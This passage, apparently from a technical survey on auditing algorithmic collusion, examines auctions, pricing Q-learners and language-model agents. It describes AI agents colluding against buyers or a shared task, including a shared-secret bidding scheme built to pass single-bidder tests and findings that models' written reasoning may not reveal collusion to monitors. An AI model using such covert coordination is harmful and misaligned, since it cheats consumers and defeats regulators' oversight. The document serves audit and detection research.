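The setting is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1. If they choose independently, the higher bid averages 2/3. If both always bid the same random number, it averages 1/2, and the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. Each bidder's own bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases, so its history looks the same. Likewise, if two sellers set prices this way and buyers take the lower one, matching prices raises the average lower price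 from 1/3 to 1/2.

In the general construction, each bid has a part that public information explains and a part it doesn't. Bidder i generates its unexplained part as

ε_i = F_i⁻¹(Φ(√ρ × z + √(1 − ρ) × e_i))

where z is a random number that the colluding bidders share, e_i is a random number private to bidder i, and ρ sets how closely the bids move together. Both random numbers come from a standard normal distribution, and so does their weighted sum at any ρ. The function Φ turns the sum into a percentile, and F_i⁻¹ turns the percentile into a bid component with exactly the distribution that bidder i would have had under competition. The bidders need no messages during the auction. They can compute z from a secret key and public data about the round.

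A single bidder's history has the same distribution whether or not the bidder colludes, so a test of that history flags colluders and non-colluders equally often. If the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also detects colluders 5% of the time.

This holds only if each bidder keeps exactly its competitive distribution and z is new and independent in every round. If z partly carries over from one round to the next, the carryover is detectable in a single bidder's history. At a persistence of 0.5, the correlation between a bidder's unexplained component in one round and the next is 0.40. The proof also covers only tests of one bidder at a time. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, a test that compared pairs of bidders on the same data detected the strongest coupling every time.

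Comparing pairs is harder in practice, because honest bidders may also move together. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days of auctions for assembling blocks on the Ethereum blockchain. To keep false alarms at 5% among the pairs they had no specific reason to suspect, a screen would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, and collecting more rounds barely lowered that threshold. One operator can lawfully have several identities, and those pairs produced very high correlations. The 0.50 figure also excludes pairs that bid at nearly the same moment, on the assumption that they share infrastructure. If some of those pairs are real competitors, 0.50 is too low.

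They also tested language models in a simulated auction, using twenty models from nineteen developers, each run with three prompts. After controlling for everything the models could see about each order, the remaining variation in their bids had an average correlation of 0.053 between two copies of the same model and essentially none between different models. This shows that sharing a model can produce some of the coupling by accident. But 0.053 is far below the floor in the Ethereum data, and the average ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 across developers, so calling this a cartel would be an overstatement.

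The proof means that normal-looking prices can't rule out collusion, so no one can use the Collusion Index to clear an agent. The proof doesn't exonerate the agents in the pricing game, whose prices are visibly above the Nash level.

### Would a regret audit catch it?

Xu and colleagues make a weaker claim about regret audits. The colluding bidders are not playing best responses. With full coupling, a bidder who values the item at v bids v/2 + σz, where σ is the size of the unexplained variation, although bidding v/2 + σz/2 would earn more. The bidder therefore has positive regret and would fail a strict enough audit.

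Honest bidders with the same amount of unexplained variation also have regret, because random departures from the best bid cost money. In the simulations, their regret was 0.0084 at σ = 0.10. Coupling two bidders strongly, at ρ = 0.9, reduced it by about 0.0060, because each could partly rely on the other to bid low at the same time. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass these colluders.

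Xu and colleagues checked this result numerically for several coalition sizes and distributions of values, but have not proved it in general. It also holds only if the unexplained variation in honest bidders' bids is error. If the variation reflects private information that makes each bid sensible, honest bidders may have almost no regret, and the auditor can set a stricter threshold. In the Ethereum data, public information left 44.5% of the variation between bidders unexplained, which could be due to error or private information.

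### Comparing what agents write with what they do

Language-model agents often leave messages in the log alongside their actions, as they did in the July 2026 incident. Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum to score the two separately. Agents spend several rounds discussing a shared task, such as assigning software tickets or transferring hospital patients, and then each makes the choices it controls. Colosseum uses a language model to score the messages for collusion and a regret measure to score the actions.

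Here regret means the shortfall in the group's score that defines Δ-collusion, not a seller's own missed profit, so an agent doing well for itself can still contribute to it. This regret is also easier to calculate than missed profit, because the designers wrote the scoring rule and each agent acts only once after the discussion. An auditor can therefore calculate the score for any alternative set of choices without estimating anything or rerunning the agents.

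To describe how far a coalition has moved from the group's goal, Nakamura and colleagues use a weighted objective:

F_λ = (1 − λ) × F_group + λ × F_coalition

The weight λ runs from 0, where the agents' objective counts only the shared task, to 1, where it counts only the coalition's aim. Suppose plan A scores 10 for the group and 2 for the coalition, while plan B scores 6 for the group and 9 for the coalition. Agents that weigh the two scores this way choose B once λ exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36. A log in which they choose B is therefore consistent with any λ above 4/11, and also with agents that misunderstood the task.

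Colosseum compares the λ the prompt was meant to produce with the λ that fits the agents' behaviour. Collusion is "unprompted" when the intended λ is zero and the fitted λ is not. In the opposite case, agents told to collude act almost as if they had no hidden aim. This can happen because they coordinate badly or because the collusive actions aren't available.

Both scores are useful because a judge that reads only messages would count collusion "on paper", which agents discuss but do not carry out, and would miss agents that damage the shared task without discussing it. The action score detects that damage, but an investigator with a log from a real deployment may lack the objective and baseline needed to calculate this score. Nakamura and colleagues also did not directly measure whether the models recognised that they were being tested.

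### Pricing agents that explain their reasoning

A language model that sets prices may also write out its reasoning, and a regulator might hope to find evidence of collusion there. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied nine models in markets with two or three firms and the same demand formula as the pricing game. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, the agents saw the previous prices and their own total profit, reasoned step by step and chose a price. One prompt asked them to maximise long-run profit, and the other added that a lower price may increase sales.

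In the three-firm markets, Lee and Park compared two maps of who influences whom. The first links one firm to another if its reasoning refers to the other's price in more than about 2% of rounds. The second links them if one firm's past prices help predict the other's next price. The overlap between the maps, from 0 to 1, is their main measure of whether the written reasoning is faithful to the behaviour. The Collusion Index here uses profits, and each model's scores are averages over six runs:

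| Model | Collusion Index | Overlap between maps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.359 | 0.406 |
| GPT-5 | 0.271 | 0.594 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.341 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.304 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.548 | 0.443 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −0.585 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.684 | 0.345 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.573 | 0.325 |

GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning by this measure and still earned more than the Nash profit. Across all runs, the correlation between the two scores was 0.25 and not statistically significant. Lee and Park conclude that reading the agents' reasoning can't serve as a safeguard by itself.

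The title of their paper goes further, claiming that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, stated its cooperative intent openly, and Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified the coordination from its reasoning. They did not measure how many collusive runs a monitor would catch. GPT-5 is a better example of what monitoring could miss, because its stated intentions matched its prices less closely. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the gap between stated and actual intent in the two-firm markets was 0.232 for GPT-5 and 0.096 for Sonnet.

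The faithfulness scores call for some caution. Every agent sees its rivals' prices in every round, so mentioning them in 2% of rounds is a very easy threshold to meet, and a high overlap may mainly show that the firms' prices move in response to one another. In the GPT-5 run that Lee and Park print in full, all six possible links appear in both maps. Their formula should give that run a score of 1, but they report 0.682. The measure of intent is also crude, because it treats a price as cooperative if it is higher than the rival's last price. Two firms that both hold the monopoly price therefore count as neutral.

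The collusion scores vary widely too. Under the profit prompt, Sonnet's three-firm index averaged 0.406 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.69. The two-firm scores are higher: 0.978 for Sonnet and 0.561 for GPT-5. However, Lee and Park give benchmark profits of 0.183 and 0.316, while the demand formula yields about 0.223 and 0.337. If they used the published benchmarks to calculate the scores, the corrected scores would be about 0.79 for Sonnet and 0.30 for GPT-5. Both models would still be above the Nash level, though GPT-5 by much less.

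Lee and Park suggest presenting the agents with hypothetical moves by a competitor to test whether their stated reasoning still holds in situations that never came up in the market. An auditor needs access to the agents themselves to run this test.

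## Mapping a frozen network's strategy by querying it

Once both firms in the pricing game settle on a steady pair of prices, a log shows how their policies respond to only one of the 225 possible situations. An auditor who can query both frozen policies can get each one's next price in all 225 situations with 450 queries.

The answers form a strategy graph, which has one node for each joint situation and one arrow from each node to the situation that the policies produce next. The graph is easy to draw in the pricing game because the programs remember only the last period. If the firms have just charged 1.9 and 1.5, and the programs then set prices of 1.5 and 1.6, the arrow runs from (1.9, 1.5) to (1.5, 1.6).

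Every node has exactly one outgoing arrow and there are finitely many nodes, so a path along the arrows eventually returns to an earlier node and repeats from there. The node or cycle that repeats is an attractor, and all the nodes that lead to it make up its basin. To find the attractors, the auditor follows the arrows from any node until the path revisits a node or reaches one whose attractor is already known. The auditor assigns every node on the path to that attractor, then starts again from an unassigned node. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) applies this procedure to learned policies that steer an agent towards a goal in a small grid world. The agent gets stuck at any attractor other than the goal, either on one square or in a loop.

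Drawing the graph requires querying every agent in the market. One firm's policy determines only half of the next price pair, so each node has 15 possible arrows, one for each price the other firm could choose. An auditor who has only one network can still list its responses, but has to supply a policy for the other firm before following any path.

### A game with three prices

Eschenbaum and Meylahn limited the pricing game to three prices so they could work out all of its Nash equilibria exactly. The low price is the one-period Nash price of 1.473, the high price is the monopoly price of 1.925, and the middle price is halfway between them at 1.699. With two firms and one period of memory, there are nine possible situations, one for each pair of last-period prices.

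Suppose that both firms always charge the low price. Every arrow then points to (low, low). Now suppose instead that each firm charges the high price if both firms charged high last time or both charged low, and charges the low price after anything else. This gives a different graph:

| Last period's prices | Next, competitive pair | Next, collusive pair |
|---|---|---|
| (low, low) | (low, low) | (high, high) |
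| (high, high) | (low, low) | (high, high) |
| Any of the other seven | (low, low) | (low, low) |

Each graph has a single attractor whose basin contains all nine situations, but the routes to it differ. One of the numbers Eschenbaum and Meylahn use to describe these routes is the attractor's in-degree, which counts the arrows that point at it, including the one from itself. The in-degree is 9 in the competitive graph and 2 in the collusive graph, where only (high, high) and (low, low) lead directly to the high prices.

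The betweenness of a node outside the attractor is the number of nodes whose path to the attractor passes through it, including the node itself. In the competitive graph, no such node lies on another's path, so the maximum betweenness is 1. In the collusive graph, the paths from all seven mixed situations pass through (low, low), giving it a betweenness of 8, the highest possible. The average path length, counting the attractor as zero steps away, is 8/9 (about 0.89) in the competitive graph and 15/9 (about 1.67) in the collusive graph.

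### Why the collusive graph has this shape

The demand formula of the pricing game gives the profits that matter here:

| Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's share | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 |
| 1.699 | 1.925 | 0.587 | 0.410 |
| 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.778 | 0.368 |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 |

The best way to undercut a rival at the high price is to charge the middle price, which earns 0.410 instead of 0.337. In the collusive graph, the firms then spend one period at the low price, earning 0.223 each, and go back to the high price. With δ again as the weight on next period's profit (the discount factor), undercutting doesn't pay when

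0.410 + 0.223δ ≤ 0.337 + 0.337δ

Calculated from unrounded profits, the gain from undercutting is 0.0725 and the loss in the next period is 0.1146, so the threat deters undercutting when δ is at least 0.0725/0.1146, or about 0.63. Neither firm gains by refusing to take part in the punishment, because any other price earns less against a rival charging the low price and leads to another period of punishment.

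Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, gives the condition for a punishment of any length T. With C and D again as the profits from cooperating and undercutting, and P_k as the profit in the k-th period of punishment, it is

D − C ≤ δ(C − P_1) + δ²(C − P_2) + … + δ^T(C − P_T)

In the three-price game, two periods at the low price lower the threshold from 0.63 to about 0.44, and permanent punishment lowers it to about 0.39. The programs' δ is 0.95, so one period is enough.

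If an undercut led straight back to the high prices, the undercutting firm would keep its extra 0.0725 and lose nothing. Either firm can undercut (high, high) by charging the middle or the low price while its rival stays high, and all four of these undercuts are profitable for one period. The four resulting nodes therefore can't have arrows directly to the collusive attractor, so the attractor's in-degree is at most 5. If all four return through the same punishing node, that node has a betweenness of at least 5. No such detour is necessary in a competitive graph, because the low price is already each firm's best response.

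### What the 101 equilibria and the learned policies look like

The three-price game has 101 equilibria. Eschenbaum and Meylahn grouped them by the outcome with the largest basin, which is the low price in the competitive group and the high price in the fully collusive one. The partly collusive group lies in between, with a profit index of 0.70. The table gives averages, with the range in brackets:

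| | Competitive (28) | Partly collusive (48) | Fully collusive (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1.00 (always 1) | 5.33 (3 to 8) | 7.52 (5 to 8) |
| In-degree of the attractor | 6.75 (5 to 9) | 4.33 (2 to 7) | 2.48 (2 to 5) |
| Average path length | 0.85 (0.8 to 0.89) | 1.38 (1.1 to 1.7) | 1.96 (1.3 to 2.3) |
| Number of attractors | 2.21 (1 to 3) | 1.33 (1 to 2) | 1.00 (always 1) |

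Maximum betweenness completely separates the competitive and fully collusive groups, and its correlation with the profit-based Collusion Index across all 101 equilibria is +0.94. The correlation for the in-degree is −0.83. The number of attractors is less useful because a competitive graph may also have only one.

Learning programs don't necessarily reach an equilibrium, so Eschenbaum and Meylahn also ran the Q-learning algorithm of Calvano and colleagues 1,800 times with 15 prices. At δ = 0.95 every run ended with profits above the competitive level, which left no competitive graphs for comparison, so they varied δ from 0.1 to 0.95. The average index rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Across all runs, the index had a correlation of +0.67 with maximum betweenness and −0.67 with the in-degree. In the runs at δ = 0.95 with an index above 0.8, the most collusive ones, the median maximum betweenness was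 223 out of a possible 224. Nearly every situation in these graphs returned to the high prices through the same node.

Pooling makes the relationship look more consistent than it would to someone auditing one market. The average in-degree at each value of δ tracks the average index almost perfectly, but individual runs scatter widely around these averages. Within the runs at δ = 0.95, the correlations are +0.73 and −0.56. At δ = 0.1, where there is almost no collusion, they are close to zero. A correlation of 0.67 means the metric accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index.

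The pattern holds for more than one algorithm. In 600 runs of Decentralized Q-learning, which has convergence guarantees that ordinary Q-learning lacks in games, the correlations were +0.66 and −0.41. These runs used five prices, and so 25 situations. When ordinary Q-learning had 21 prices and twice as much training, the correlations weakened to +0.60 and −0.35, partly because almost every run was collusive, which left little variation to explain.

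Varying δ changes both the incentives and the outcome, so Eschenbaum and Meylahn ran another comparison with δ fixed at 0.95. They paired policies from separate training runs. These rematched pairs mostly compete because each policy has adapted to its original partner. The 500 rematched pairs had an average index of 0.14, against 0.65 for the 500 pairs that had trained together. Across all 1,000 pairs, the correlations were +0.69 and −0.60.

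Within the rematched pairs alone, however, maximum betweenness was almost uninformative, with a correlation of +0.06. These graphs had an average maximum betweenness of 89 even though the firms mostly competed. Eschenbaum and Meylahn attribute this to bottlenecks left over from the two collusive policies, but chance may also explain it. In a large graph whose arrows point at random, the biggest tree of nodes draining into one point of a cycle contains about 48% of all nodes on average, so a bottleneck of several dozen nodes out of 225 is unremarkable. A maximum betweenness of 223 is much harder to explain by chance.

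Randomness matters because training barely changes much of a lookup table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that as exploration fades, the programs visit only a narrow set of situations, so many other cells keep their starting values or reflect only a handful of trials. The graph still includes arrows from these rarely visited situations, though the programs learned little about them. A single attractor doesn't prove that a pair learned a punishment scheme. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found one in 89.3% of their trained pairs, but they dispute that those pairs had learned to punish.

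### What the shape of the graph can't tell an auditor

An auditor can calculate these metrics without knowing demand, costs or even which node stands for which prices. This is useful when firms refuse to disclose market data, but it also means the auditor can't tell from the metrics whether the attractor has a high price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff above which a graph counts as collusive, and they warn that a bottleneck may come from an operational constraint or from an arbitrary response in a rarely visited situation. They propose that an authority use the graph as a screen to find responses that need closer study.

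The metrics also miss collusion that relies on permanent punishment. Suppose each firm in the three-price game charges the high price if both did so last time, and the low price otherwise. Then (high, high) leads to itself, and the other eight situations all lead to (low, low). In the larger basin, the attractor has an in-degree of 8 and the maximum betweenness is 1, as in a competitive graph. Yet two firms that start at the high price stay there as long as neither undercuts.

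Almost all of the 28 equilibria in the competitive group are of this kind, which is why that group averages more than two attractors. Reading the metrics from the highest-priced attractor instead doesn't solve the problem, because the correlation for maximum betweenness then drops from +0.94 to about +0.02. The problem seems smaller for learned policies, since play ended in the largest basin in 97.7% of the Q-learning runs.

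The method also assumes that each policy always produces the same output in a given situation. If a policy randomises, a situation can have several possible arrows, each with a probability, and the auditor must repeat each query many times to estimate those probabilities.

### Adding prices to the graph

An auditor who knows which prices each node stands for can check directly whether the attractors are expensive. Zhou's *Beyond price traces* (2026), a preprint that Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite, proposes an audit of policy graphs labelled with prices. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), sets out the steps of an audit that fits this description. It gives each attractor an elevation based on where its average price lies relative to the Nash and monopoly prices, then weights the elevation by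 the size of the basin. The total, called Attractor Collusion Risk, counts only elevation above a chosen threshold. In its simplest form this would be

risk = Σ (share of situations in the basin) × max(0, elevation − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.3, the pair that punishes once and returns scores 0.70, since all nine situations lead to an attractor at the monopoly price. The competitive pair scores 0. The pair that punishes permanently scores only 0.08, because the monopoly attractor has one situation in its basin. That attractor appears in the labelled graph, but weighting by basin size nearly removes it from the score. If a log shows that the firms are already at the high price, the auditor should report that attractor's price directly, however small its basin.

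The labels again require market data, because the auditor must know or estimate the Nash and monopoly prices. The disclosure also includes an optional comparison between agents trained with and without information about past prices. This comparison requires training new agents, and an auditor who doesn't know how the originals were trained can't be sure of reproducing the right conditions.

### Reading a deep network's pricing policy

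The number of situations soon becomes too large to list. With n firms, m prices and a memory of l periods, there are m^(nl) situations. In the pricing game, a second period of memory would raise the number from 225 to 50,625, and adding a third firm as well would raise it to more than 11 million. Eschenbaum and Meylahn note that the learning algorithms face the same problem, so deployed systems will probably work from a compressed description of the past.

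Banerjee's pricing agents are deep Q-networks, neural networks that take the situation as input and output an estimated value for every available action. Two sellers compete under the same demand formula as in the pricing game. Their prices over the last eight periods have about 6.6 × 10^18 possible combinations, but each network receives only four facts: its own price level, its rival's price level, whether and how sharply the rival has been raising or cutting its price, and how long that movement has lasted. Five price levels for each seller, five kinds of movement and three durations make 375 possible inputs. The network chooses one of six moves relative to the rival's current price, from four grid steps below it to three above.

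An auditor could therefore use 375 queries to list everything one of these networks would do, and describe each answer in ordinary language, such as "match a rival that has recently made a small cut". The answers alone wouldn't be enough to draw a strategy graph with 375 nodes, because an input doesn't determine which input comes next. For example, rival prices of 1.71 and 1.86 both count as "high", but if the network charges one step more than its rival, it moves to 1.79 in the first case, which is also "high", and to 1.94 in the second, which is "very high". The auditor still needs the underlying prices to follow a path.

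Banerjee trained 100 pairs of networks and found that they charged about 1.646 on average, or 0.38 on the price-based Collusion Index. To interpret their strategies, Banerjee changed one network's price for five periods and recorded its rival's response. When the network cut its price by two grid steps, or about 0.157, the rival lowered its own by about 0.057, and when the cut was three steps, the rival lowered its own by 0.074. The rival raised its price by 0.099 after a two-step increase and by 0.066 after a three-step increase. Banerjee concludes that the networks punish cuts and accommodate increases.

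The directions fit both that reading and ordinary competition. Under this demand formula, a seller's most profitable one-period price rises and falls with its rival's. If the rival started at 1.646, a seller that maximized only its current-period profit would move its price by about 0.07 after a two-step change and 0.10 after a three-step change, in either direction. The networks' responses to cuts were smaller than this. A seller that copied half of every change in its rival's price would also pass the test.

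Banerjee's forced price cuts give stronger evidence that undercutting is costly. Each test started from a history in which both sellers had held the same high price for eight periods. One network was then forced to cut its price by three steps, and afterwards both followed their own policies again. Over 800 tests, the cut earned an average of 0.042 more in the first period but lost 0.288 in discounted profit afterwards. That loss would deter a seller that considered only this cut, but it doesn't establish on its own that the rival's policy is a punishment scheme.

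With access to the weights, or to an interface that returns the action values, the auditor can also see the values a network assigns to actions it doesn't choose. Banerjee fed the same high-price situations to networks trained in two kinds of market. In one, buyers committed part of their future purchases to any seller that cut its price by enough, which protected that seller from later retaliation. Networks trained in that market preferred a price cut in 46.9% of the situations where the rival was holding a high price, compared with 18.4% for networks from the ordinary market. Neither group's inputs showed whether buyers made such commitments, so the difference reflected their training.

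### When prices are continuous

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studies neural networks that can charge any price within a range. This makes the number of possible situations infinite, so the graph becomes a continuous map from one pair of prices to the next. The networks also randomise their prices, producing an average and a spread for each situation. To get a single price for each situation, Frick froze the weights and used only the average. An auditor can do the same, but the system in the market may have been sampling around that average.

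When Frick forced one network to depart from the settled prices, about half of the sessions went into a small two-period oscillation that died away as prices returned to their earlier levels. An auditor who rounded prices to a coarse grid might miss the oscillation or mistake it for a permanent cycle. The auditor could usually catch the mistake by repeating the analysis with a finer grid, or could follow the unrounded prices long enough to see the oscillation fade.

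A neural network can be easier to sample than a table. Each cell of a table can hold an unrelated value, but changing a network's weights changes its answers in many situations at once, so nearby prices will often produce similar answers. A few hundred well-spaced queries may therefore give a fair picture of the whole policy. However, a network can also change its behaviour sharply at a particular price. If the sample lacks points close to that price on both sides, it may not show where the change happens, or may miss it entirely.

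### What a sample would miss

Eschenbaum and Meylahn worry that sampling could miss the responses that reveal a bottleneck. That risk depends on how the auditor samples. Asking for a single next step from random situations gives only disconnected transitions. If the auditor instead follows each path to its end, a common bottleneck is easy to find, because most paths run through it. In the collusive three-price graph, every path except the one from (high, high) starts at the punishing node or leads to it.

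Small basins are much easier to miss. If two firms in the full pricing game punish permanently, the collusive attractor may be the only situation in its basin. A hundred random starting points would have about a 36% chance of including it, or about 0.2% if the firms remember two periods and the basin still contains one situation. A sample that misses it would make the policies look competitive, even if the real firms had been charging the monopoly price for years.

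It is better to begin with the prices in the log and then try departures from them. In a two-firm market with 15 prices, each firm can depart from a given pair of prices in 14 ways, so there are only 28 one-period departures by a single firm to test. This number doesn't grow with the length of the network's memory, but longer departures require many more queries. A firm can charge something other than its usual price for three periods in a row in 14³, or 2,744, ways, and a policy may respond only to certain sequences.

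An auditor who finds no clue in the log about where to look can still use random queries to set an upper limit on how common a behaviour is. If 3,000 independent queries don't turn it up, the auditor can say with about 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the situations they were sampling from. The limit doesn't apply to other situations. For example, a language-model agent reads text as well as prices, so a message from another agent may change what it does at a price the auditor has already tested.

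## Is the response to a deviation a punishment?

An experimenter can test how a pair of agents responds to an undercut by forcing one agent to undercut the other. The experimenter freezes both policies, lets the pair settle, and then overrides one agent for a single period, making it charge the price that earns it the most in that period against its rival's current price. The rival follows its own policy throughout, and the agent that cut its price returns to its own policy in the next period. Economists call this an impulse-response test.

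In the pricing game, if both firms have settled at 1.78, the rival responds to the cut by lowering its price to about 1.54, and both firms are usually back at 1.78 within five to seven periods. Calvano and colleagues found that the agent that cut its price lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 pairs. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of them, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices or to the same cycle of prices.

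Calvano and colleagues infer a learned strategy from this pattern:

- The rival reacts to the cut by lowering its own price.
- The reaction makes the cut unprofitable.
- So the agents have learned a punishment scheme, and the scheme keeps prices high.

Nobody disputes the measured reaction and loss for this game. The conclusion that the reaction is a punishment goes beyond these measurements, because it also explains why neither agent cuts its price when no experimenter intervenes. An agent might instead keep its price high because it never learned that a cut would be profitable.

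Rivals in simulated markets don't always react to a deviation. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports a clear drop in the rival's price in only two of 50 experiments. In the other 48, the agents didn't change their prices.

### The case for punishment

The forced price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of the original tests, and cuts of other sizes were almost never profitable either. Agents that had no memory, and so could not punish, set prices fairly close to the competitive level. In about half of the runs, each agent ended up playing a best response at the prices it normally saw. In the average run, an agent lost only 0.2% of its profit by not playing a best response.

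Another observation is less convincing as evidence of punishment. After a small price cut, both agents briefly charged even less than the cut price. Calvano and colleagues considered this hard to explain if the pair were a stable system drifting back to its resting point. But neighbouring cells in a lookup table can hold unrelated prices, so the agents' prices can jump to any level on the way back.

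They also found that rivals made larger percentage cuts under the learning settings that produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. Their own figures suggest that these cuts were larger simply because the rivals started from higher prices. Most rivals responded with a price between about 1.5 and 1.6, whether they had settled at 1.62, 1.78 or 1.93.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguish genuine collusion, in which a punishment scheme sustains the high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the agents are simply missing opportunities to earn more. To see when each occurs, they simulated a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2, and compared two ways of exploring. Some agents experimented at random. Others started with every entry in their table set too high, so each price they tried did worse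 than expected, and they lowered its entry and tried another.

Without memory, the random explorers almost always ended at the lowest price above cost, about 1.07. The agents with inflated starting values ended at much higher prices, although they could not punish anyone. With one period of memory, the random explorers still priced competitively if they gave future profit little weight. If they gave it enough weight, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit, and their rivals punished forced price cuts.

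This is good evidence that random exploration prevents one kind of mistake, but weaker evidence that the remaining high prices are genuine, because the weight on future profit also affects how the agents learn. The original paper acknowledges that lowering this weight makes each new result count for more when an agent revises its table.

### High prices without punishment

Banchio and Mantegazza found a different way for agents to cooperate by mistake. In their model, as Calvano and colleagues summarise it, two agents without memory repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents should therefore learn to defect, but they may instead alternate between defecting and cooperating.

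Each agent keeps one estimate of what cooperating is worth and another for defecting, and it updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Roughly, when both agents defect, both earn little and lower their estimates for defecting, until cooperation looks better and they switch at about the same time. Occasional experiments with defection then raise that estimate again. The two estimates move together, staying about equal. This requires limited random exploration, and agents that explore more learn to defect. An agent that updates both estimates every period is also less likely to get stuck in this pattern.

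Neither agent in this model can respond to the other's last move, so a punishment scheme can't explain the cooperation. Lambin argues more broadly that simultaneous learning produces the high prices set by pricing agents, and that their apparent punishments are spurious.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that pricing agents can also learn reward-punishment schemes that are fully independent of the rival's actions. Courthoud calls this self-punishment. For example, an agent might follow its own price cut with several periods of unprofitably low prices, which would make the cut a bad choice even if the rival did nothing. An auditor who looked only for responses to a rival's price would miss this.

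### Five controls

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran five checks on their frozen pairs, using the strict definition of a punishment scheme from Friedman and Abreu.

If the reaction were aimed at undercutting, a price rise shouldn't provoke it. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises also set off price wars, and that agents sometimes settle on outcomes worse than Nash and penalise departures from those. In the audit, raising one agent's price to the monopoly level made the rival cut its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. The response is therefore not specific to undercutting, but it could still be punishment. Calvano and colleagues pointed out in reply to Epivent and Lambin that Friedman's threat also responds to any departure, though they still found it puzzling that agents would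 learn by trial and error to punish higher prices.

Another check replaced the training partner with a scripted opponent that charges a cooperative price until the agent undercuts it, and the Nash price from then on. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut this opponent within four periods and never cooperated again. The opponent had to start at the cooperative price, because otherwise the opening prices would have counted as undercutting and it would have charged the Nash price from the beginning.

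This result rules out a general ability to recognise a punisher and avoid provoking it. It is weaker evidence about whether the agents punish others, since an agent can issue threats without being good at responding to them. The policies were also frozen, so they could not learn what this opponent would do.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then compared each agent's response to its rival's last price with the most profitable one-period response. The rank correlation averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 between agents. They conclude that the policies have no consistent best-response logic away from the usual prices. However, an agent that followed Friedman's threat perfectly would also score low, because it would charge a high price after one of the rival's 15 possible prices and the Nash price after the other 14. If the rival's usual price is the tenth lowest, this policy's correlation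 with a steadily rising curve is about 0.12. This check therefore can't distinguish an inconsistent policy from a simple threat.

They regard the return to the usual prices as the pivotal test. In 914 pairs (89%), a single attractor drew in all 225 situations, so play had to return there after any disturbance. To see how much of this is due to training, they filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random values and ran the same test:

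| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced cuts followed by a return to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average share of situations in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |

A return to the old prices is therefore weak evidence of strategy, because random tables produce one 70% of the time, though training makes the return faster and more reliable. Calvano and colleagues found something similar. In 92% of their runs, every situation led back to the usual prices, which they took to mean that the agents had learned to restart cooperation. The result fits either interpretation, because a genuine punishment scheme can also have a single attractor, as does the rule in the three-price game that punishes once and then returns.

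The last check is whether the agents could have stored a punishment scheme. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such schemes by hand in the same 225-by-15 table. Each scheme faced a scripted rival that undercut for five periods. One punished for exactly those five periods and then stopped, while the other punished permanently, using its own last price as a record that punishment had begun. So if the trained agents lack a punishment scheme, the size of their table isn't the reason.

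### Why one deviation isn't enough

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, had objected that strategies without a punishment scheme can also produce the drop and return. Showing that one particular cut fails to pay doesn't establish an equilibrium, since some other departure may pay.

With only two prices, Nash and monopoly, they could check every pair of strategies. There are four situations, so each agent has 16 possible strategies and there are 256 pairs. At the pricing game's usual weight on future profit, and without exploration, three of these pairs are equilibria in their sense, which requires a best response in every situation. One always charges the low price, and the other two can sustain the high price. The punishment for an undercut is permanent under "grim trigger" and lasts one period under "win-stay lose-shift", as it does in the collusive pair from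 the three-price game.

In 1,000 training runs, 41% of pairs learned win-stay lose-shift, 2.4% learned grim trigger and 3.6% learned always to charge the low price. About 53% ended with strategies that were not an equilibrium, although some of those pairs may also have charged high prices. The two punishing strategies, win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger, accounted for 55% of runs when exploration faded very slowly, but only 1% when it faded quickly.

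den Boer and colleagues use these figures to argue that Q-learning doesn't systematically learn to collude. The figures also show that it can learn a real punishment scheme in a small enough game. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which also uses a simplified market, similarly reports that its most successful algorithms learned win-stay lose-shift.

With 15 prices, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, which is too many to list, but an auditor who already has a pair of policies doesn't need to list them.

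### The exact best response

For each agent, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held the partner's table fixed and calculated the most profitable plan against it. If the partner charges r(s) in situation s, the value of the best plan from there satisfies

V(s) = max_p [profit(p, r(s)) + 0.95 × V(p, r(s))]

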